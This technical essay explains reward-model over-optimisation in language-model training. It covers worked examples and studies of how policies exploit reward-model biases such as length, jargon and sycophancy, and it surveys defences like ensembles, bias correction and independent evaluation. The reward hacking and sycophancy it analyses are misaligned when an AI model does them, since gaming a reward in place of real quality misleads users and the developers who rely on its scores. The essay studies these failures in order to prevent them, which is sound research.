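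$$\frac{b^2\sigma_\ell^2}{\sigma_q^2+b^2\sigma_\ell^2}.$$

The policy can gain reward with little divergence by writing longer answers, because its answers already vary so much in length. If the standard deviation of answer length were 400 words instead of 200, length would supply 80% of the gain.

So far the extra words only waste the reader's time. Suppose readers also mind them, and that the true value of the policy falls by 0.05 times the square of the added length, again in hundreds of words. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, which equals $1/\beta$ in this example. The true gain is then $d-0.2d^2$:

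| $d$ | Added words | Gain in reward | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | 500 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 800 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 12 | −1.2 |

Over-optimisation starts at $d=2.5$, after which the policy gets worse as the reward rises. The reward rises at the same rate before and after that point.

### Biases in judges and in reward models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured five biases: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible. The study then compared the choices of four reward models and three prompted judges with the majority vote of three people, on 100 pairs per feature. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half of the pairs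 for jargon and vagueness.

All four reward models had trained on the same Skywork preference data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues could look for the biases in the labels as well. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response had the feature, the label favoured jargon 54.4% of the time and list formatting 65.5% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the biased features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices. Jargon is the clearest case of a bias growing between labels and reward model, since the labels favoured it only slightly but the reward model strongly preferred it and people didn't. Lists are a weaker case, because people also liked them on the rewritten pairs.

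The judges in this study didn't write the reward models' training labels, so the study doesn't show whether a judge's bias carries over to a reward model. It does suggest that some biases would be stronger in labels from a judge than in labels from people. The prompted judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, while the reward models chose it about as often as people did. These judges would have made the sycophancy in the labels worse, although Shapira and colleagues suggest that model-based oversight could avoid annotators' sycophancy.

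A written principle may not prevent this either. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had three models rank responses under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. They then fitted a reward, a weighted sum of named behaviours, to each model's rankings. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, so the fitted reward encouraged it. The weight was close to zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B.

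The same paper contains the most direct test of whether bias passes from the labels to the reward model and then to the policy. A model had to recommend one of two occupations for a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. Gaebler and colleagues took the preference labels that went against the stereotype and flipped each with a chosen probability. They trained ordinary neural reward models on the result, used each one to select responses, and fine-tuned a policy on the selected responses. The reward models largely reproduced the bias in the labels. As the flip probability rose, the policies recommended stereotypical jobs substantially more often. They also recommended stereotypical films substantially more often, although the training had not included films.

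A judge can also favour responses from models related to it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that each judge it tested favoured its own student, meaning a model trained on text from the judge or a related language model. The effect was larger for smaller students, and hard to detect on subjective questions because they have no answer key. This bias matters most when a preference dataset mixes responses from several models, since the labels may then teach the reward model to recognise one family's style. If all the responses come from one policy, they differ less in this respect, though some may still resemble the judge's own writing more than others.

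### From a small tilt to a large shift

Optimisation can turn a small bias in the labels into a large change in behaviour. The gap of 0.12 in the first example corresponds to a three-point bias in the labels. Suppose half of the starting policy's responses have the feature that the labels favour, and that responses with and without it otherwise score alike. The best policy under the penalised objective multiplies the odds of the feature by $e^{0.12/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, that is a factor of 3.3, which raises the share of responses with the feature from 50% to 77%.

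The change also depends on how often the policy's responses have the feature at the start. If only 1% do, the same factor raises the share to about 3%. Weak optimisation therefore adds little sycophancy to a policy that can answer a question correctly and almost never agrees with a user's wrong answer.

Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of this effect on factual questions, adding either a user's mistaken suggestion or a user's objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. As N grew, best-of-N selection made responses more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. So optimisation amplifies the reward model's preference on each prompt, whether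 for agreement or correction.

An average gap in scores reliably predicts the direction of optimisation's effect only when optimisation is weak. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can outweigh many mediocre ones. The same selection for overrated responses can spoil West-of-N labels.

Score gaps also affect which habits a policy learns first. In the simplest case, a policy chooses between two responses with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, and picks the first with probability $p=\sigma(u)$. The slope of its expected reward is

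$$\frac{d}{du}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = p(1-p)(r_1-r_2).$$

If the two scores are nearly equal, the slope is nearly zero and the policy barely changes. This explains Razin and colleagues' result on low reward variance. They also prove that the same reward model can give high variance for one starting policy and low variance for another, so no reward model is best for training every policy.

Biased labels may also affect how fast training changes each trait. Suppose the reward model puts a gap of 0.2 between a correct and an incorrect answer, and a gap of 1 between a long and a short one. If the model being trained starts at even odds on both traits, the reward's slope is five times as steep for length as for correctness, so training changes length much faster. Scaling up every score by the same factor speeds up both changes but keeps the ratio between the slopes the same.

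### How far a policy can follow its reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the rise and fall that the linear example produces in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences instead. They scored pairs of responses with this "gold" model and always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and measured the gold score of its responses.

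The gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ defined as before, these curves fitted best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that depend on the method and the proxy, and $\beta$ is not the penalty weight. The first curve has the same form as the one in the linear example, where $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$. The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, and the second at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to $N=1{,}000$ and then checked it at $N=60{,}000$, which gives evidence that the formula holds beyond the data used to choose it.

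Larger proxies and more labels gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped, but training on the same labels four times didn't. The penalty on divergence worked like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score achievable at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

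Noise alone can't explain the fall. If a proxy equals the gold score plus independent normal noise, then for each extra point of proxy score the expected gold score rises by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

With equal variances, the gain is half a point, which is disappointing but never negative. The gold score falls only if the errors are of another kind, such as a feature that helps up to a point and then does harm, or noise with much more frequent extreme values.

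The gold model in this design provides both the labels and the definition of quality, so the curves measure only what goes wrong in the second stage. If the gold model had a strong length bias, long answers would count as good, and the results would not show it.

Later work on newer models supports the general picture. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits policies trained without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging quality. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to study how much true reward a given number of labels can yield.

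Their theory gives an upper bound on the gain. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of true reward across responses, $K$ the allowed divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of the labelled responses that are relevant to a new prompt. Then

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit arises because moving a normal distribution's average by $\delta$ standard deviations requires a divergence of $\delta^2/2$. The second arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the highest of $2M$ normal draws lies at most about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average. Divergence beyond $\log(pM)$ therefore brings no improvement that the labels can support and gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model's errors.

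Under this bound, more data helps little. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%. In experiments over that range, Aouad and colleagues found that the best gold score did grow roughly with the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well, but $M$ and its square root fitted badly.

They also trained proxies on Bradley–Terry labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones. Growth was still slow, though the fit was slightly looser. But the noise was random and the gold model again defined quality, so the limit is on how much a policy can gain from correct information. Bias in the labelling model would make those labels less useful to people without changing the measured curve. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

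### Ensembles

A policy exploits errors in one reward model, so an obvious defence is to use several. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, copied Gao and colleagues' design with smaller open models and reversed 25% of the gold model's labels at random. They trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, and combined their scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

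With invented scores and a multiple of one half:

| Response | Scores from five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Flaw that one model overrates | 3, 3, 3, 3, 13 | 5 | 3 | −3 |
| Flaw that all five overrate | 13, 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The mean still selects the response that a single model overrates, while the other two rules select the sound one. Coste and colleagues similarly found that, in best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 responses with noisy labels, the mean over-optimised and the two cautious rules didn't. With noisy labels, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models reached final gold scores up to about 75% higher than single models did, compared with about 30% higher with clean labels.

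In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small divergence penalty. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered the final score.

None of the three rules helps with the last row of the table. Write model $i$'s error on a response as $c+e_i$, where $c$ is common to all members and the $e_i$ are independent with equal variance. The mean of $k$ models has error variance

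$$\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(e)}{k}.$$

A larger ensemble shrinks the second term but not the first. The disagreement between members also depends only on the $e_i$, so the variance penalty doesn't depend on $c$. Random flips mostly produce errors of the $e_i$ kind when models fit different noise in the data, which is why the 25% noise in Coste and colleagues' experiment suited ensembles. The labelling model in the linear example also gets 25% of its labels wrong, but all five reward models would learn the same length term from it.

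*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles of separately pretrained reward models outperformed ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and that both outperformed single models. Yet policies still learned to produce flawed outputs that every member overrated. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), later work has made ensembles more efficient by giving one shared network several scoring layers, or by training small add-on weights for each member, and the add-ons resisted exploitation better. These designs vary the network, so if one labelling model supplies all the labels, every member still shares that model's bias.

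### Removing one bias at a time

If a developer knew $b$ in the linear example, they could subtract $0.5\ell$ from every score and recover quality exactly. Real reward models respond to many correlated features. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU stayed the same.

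Without the length penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues describe this as the policy shifting to another feature that the reward model scores too highly. There may also be a simpler cause, since caveats add words and a length penalty directly rewards the policy for leaving them out. Either way, a developer who measured only length would have counted the run as a success. In the 2024 study of direct alignment, adding a length term to the loss didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

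Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward model with new training pairs. They had GPT-4o rewrite rejected responses to add one of the five biases, and kept the original chosen responses as the winners. After fine-tuning on these pairs and some ordinary ones, the reward model's disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. The reward models hadn't favoured either of these features more than people did, so training against them overcorrected. Measuring each bias first would avoid this. The study didn't train a policy on the corrected rewards.

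A different approach restricts what the reward can learn. Gaebler and colleagues' reward is a weighted sum of judge-scored criteria, using 89 of the 329 written from the constitution. One criterion measures whether the policy treats comparable people differently, but not which group benefits. Its weight can therefore discourage unequal treatment but can't directly reward a stereotype. The job recommendations hardly changed as the researchers added more gender bias to the labels.

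Named criteria also revealed the sycophancy in Gemma's rankings. Gaebler and colleagues replaced sycophancy's positive weight with a penalty and measured the difference in a policy's rating of a text when the user claimed to like it rather than dislike it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference for all three base models, including on kinds of text they hadn't trained on. Some difference remained, partly because the judge's sycophancy scores were imprecise.

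Among the remedies, this is the best evidence that a correction carries over to the trained policy, but the optimisation was mild. The reward was used only to choose the best of a fixed set of candidates for fine-tuning, so the policy could not search for responses that the judge would wrongly score highly. Scoring dozens of criteria per response also takes much more computation than running an ordinary reward model.

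### Labelling models from different families

Taking labels from several unrelated models can reduce the shared error in the labels themselves. Suppose two labelling models each label half of the pairs, with length terms of 0.5 and 0.1. The reward model's length term would be near 0.3, and in the linear example length would account for about 26% of the gain in reward instead of 50%. If the two biases had opposite signs, they could cancel.

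No published experiment seems to have compared reward models trained on labels from one model family with reward models trained on labels from several, with everything else equal. The indirect evidence is mixed. Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS gave sycophancy weights of different signs, so mixing their labels would probably weaken that bias. But Bharadwaj and colleagues tested judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the judges' average preference for sycophantic responses was so high that at least two of the three must have favoured them. Mixing labels like these would still produce a reward that favours sycophancy. Different developers may train on similar web text and similar human preferences, so their models may share the same errors.

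Before paying for a full dataset, a developer can check whether to mix labels from several models. Rewritten pairs like those in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study show each candidate labeller's bias on one feature at a time, and a mixture is worth having where the biases differ in direction or size. If the developer records which model wrote each label, they can also train a separate reward model on each model's labels later. Disagreement between these reward models can expose a bias that wouldn't show up by comparing reward models trained with different random seeds.

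### Judges that share the bias

Suppose a developer evaluates the policy from the linear example with a judge that has the same length bias as the labelling model. At $d=5$, readers find the policy no better than the one it started from, but the judge scores it 10 points higher and would pick its typical response almost every time. Further training would make the policy worse for readers and raise the judge's score further.

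This can happen even when the judge is not the labelling model. Preference leakage shows that belonging to the same model family can be enough to distort a comparison, and two unrelated judges may both score long answers higher. A second reward model trained on the same labels is no better, for the same reason that ensembles fail. Agreement among such evaluators shows that the policy has learned what they all reward, which may be quality, length or both.

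Human labels on an existing benchmark don't fully solve the problem either. Lamparth and colleagues prove that on a fixed set of responses, removing a bias, moving it to another feature and overcorrecting it can all produce identical scores, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known. The three outcomes differ in what the optimised policy writes. They therefore recommend optimising at least two starting policies against the corrected reward, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. None of the 30 published mitigation studies they surveyed reports enough to show that a bias was removed.

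A useful evaluation therefore needs fresh responses from the trained policy and judgements that are independent of the labelling model. An answer key or a set of tests can judge facts, code and mathematics, but people have to judge taste and tone. Some of the pairs they compare should be similar in length, so that length alone can't explain a preference for the new policy.
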